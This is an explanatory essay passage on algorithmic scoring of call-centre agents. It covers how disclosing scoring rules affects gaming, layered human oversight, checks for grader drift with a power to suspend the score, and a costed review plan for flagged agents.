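Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% larger than that of the secret ordinary rule, so the robust design removed 59% of the increase caused by disclosure. Given the standard error, the true value of the 9.3% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put this figure at about 8%. The later title replaces "proof" with "robust", which fits the results better.

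People changed their behaviour even when the rule was secret, but less often in the direction it rewarded. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes were in that direction, compared with 75.4% when participants knew the rule. Most of these estimates are too imprecise to interpret individually, but together they suggest that a secret score can change how people work without encouraging them to do anything useful.

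#### What the Kenyan result means for a workplace

The experiment measured the harm from disclosure but not its main benefit, because participants had no wrong decision to appeal. As a rough comparison, if disclosure made the luck in a call-centre agent's quarterly score 9% larger, the number of wrong flags would rise from about 41 to 47. Disclosure would still reduce wrongful dismissals if knowing the criteria helped more than six of those 47 agents to clear themselves. The Kenyan percentage won't apply exactly to a call centre, but six successful challenges would be easy to exceed.

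There are good reasons to be cautious about this method. Phone use predicted the participants' characteristics poorly, explaining only about 3% of the differences in income. Participants could earn at most about $10 a week, whereas an agent could lose her whole salary and would have years to get better at gaming her score. The method also treats every response to the score as a distortion. According to the 2020 draft, the model doesn't cover behaviour that causes the outcome, but an agent who learns to solve problems faster because the score rewards it is doing what her employer wants. A robust rule that ignores this might give skills too little weight just because people can learn them.

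An employer would also have to find out how easy each criterion is to fake. The call centre could pay small random bonuses for individual criteria over several months, with no jobs at risk, and measure how much the marks rise. A survey would be cheaper and may help somewhat. When the researchers asked people hypothetical questions, the answers suggested that calls were only 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, while the experiment found a ratio of about 14. Even so, the model predicted that a rule for income based on the survey would achieve about 80% of the improvement, though a rule for intelligence would achieve none.

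The call centre could disclose its criteria and adjust their weights so that agents don't get an easy script to follow. It might tell agents that they earn marks for confirming that the customer's problem is solved, show them every mark after the call, and give little weight to sympathetic phrases. It would still have to check that customers called back less often when agents scored well on solving problems. If a criterion becomes worthless once agents know about it, the call centre has more reason to drop it than to dismiss people over it in secret.

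### Checking the whole system and being able to stop it

A reviewer who sees one agent at a time can't easily notice that the software has become harsher to everyone. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of oversight. In *real-time oversight*, someone checks and corrects individual results. In *systemic oversight*, someone looks for patterns across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system. In *compliance oversight*, someone makes sure the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. In the call centre, the reviewer, an analyst and a compliance officer might each handle one of these, with a clear way to pass problems to the others.

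Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a company can't prove that its oversight works by counting completed reviews. Their framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar, gives employers a useful way to divide up the work. But it isn't an experiment, so it doesn't show that a company with three kinds of oversight makes fewer mistakes than a company with one.

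The analyst's first task would be to *check that the score still tracks the outcome it stands for*. Each quarter she could compare agents' scores with how often their customers call back about the same problem. If agents with high scores used to have far fewer repeat calls and no longer do, they have probably learned to score well without solving more problems. The change may have other causes, such as a new product that generates repeat calls no matter who answers, so she should compare agents who handle similar calls. The company must also keep repeat calls out of the score, even if it is tempted to reward agents for having few of them.

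She could also keep 100 old calls and have the grader mark them again after every software update. The calls haven't changed, so any shift in the average must come from the grader. If the marks for individual calls typically moved up or down by about 10 points, chance would shift the average of 100 calls by only about 1 point. A drop of 7.4 points, like the one in the earlier example, would be obvious. This check takes almost no work and would prevent the update's 157 extra flags, which would take 314 hours to review at two hours each.

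Somebody needs the *power to suspend the score*, because a warning is useless if nobody can act on it. The company could agree, before anyone's targets depend on the answer, that a shift of more than 3 points stops all flags until the analyst has found the cause. The person with this power should not be the manager who bought the grader. During a suspension, the company would have to rely on something else, probably supervisors who listen to a few calls each and may have favourites. It should be ready to postpone dismissals for a quarter rather than base them on those supervisors' judgments.

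### A review plan for the call centre

The call centre can reduce the 134 hours needed for the 67 flags by first dropping those of agents whose last two quarters average 60 or above. This leaves about 17 wrong flags and 23 right ones. An agent whose work has just collapsed may be missed for a quarter, but she will get coaching and a new flag if the problem continues. New agents without a previous score should go straight to a full review.

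| Step | Hours per quarter | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 100 old calls again after each update | About 1 | Reveals a harsher or more lenient grader before it affects anyone |
| Average each flagged agent's last two quarters | About 1 | Reduces 67 flags to about 40 |
| Review each remaining flag for two hours | 80 | Adds evidence that the score doesn't include |
| Review 20 random unflagged agents for two hours each | 40 | Hides which cases have flags and gives an independent check on the grader |

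The total is about 122 hours, so the company could pay for the 20 random reviews with the time it saves by averaging.

Those 20 reviews won't find many of the 11 agents who are truly below 60 but have no flag. A random 20 of the 933 unflagged agents will include on average only 0.2 of the 11, and about four times out of five will include none. One quarter's sample also gives a weak estimate of how many agents the system misses. Even if all 20 reviews found agents at or above 60, as many as 14% of unflagged agents could still plausibly be below it. The company would have to combine several years of checks to estimate such a rare error well.

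Random reviews are much better at measuring errors that affect everyone. If reviewers marked 10 calls for each of the 20 agents, they could compare 200 human marks with the grader's, enough to reveal an average difference of a couple of points. To find the missed agents, perhaps to offer them coaching, the company would do better to review agents who score just above the cut-off. About 8 of the 11 missed agents are among the 92 who score between 60 and 65, so reviewing 20 of that group would find 1 or 2.

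If the two-hour reviews overturned half of the 17 wrong flags and a tenth of the 23 right ones, the company would dismiss about 30 agents, 9 of them wrongly. That is much better than 41 mistakes out of 67, but the reviews may overturn fewer than half of the wrong flags, because the flags that remain after the averaging are harder to judge.

The company could test this by choosing 10 of the 30 at random and giving them another quarter with coaching instead of dismissing them. If several recovered, it would know that its reviewers were still confirming too many flags, although the coaching might explain some of the recoveries. But about seven agents would give poor service for three more months.
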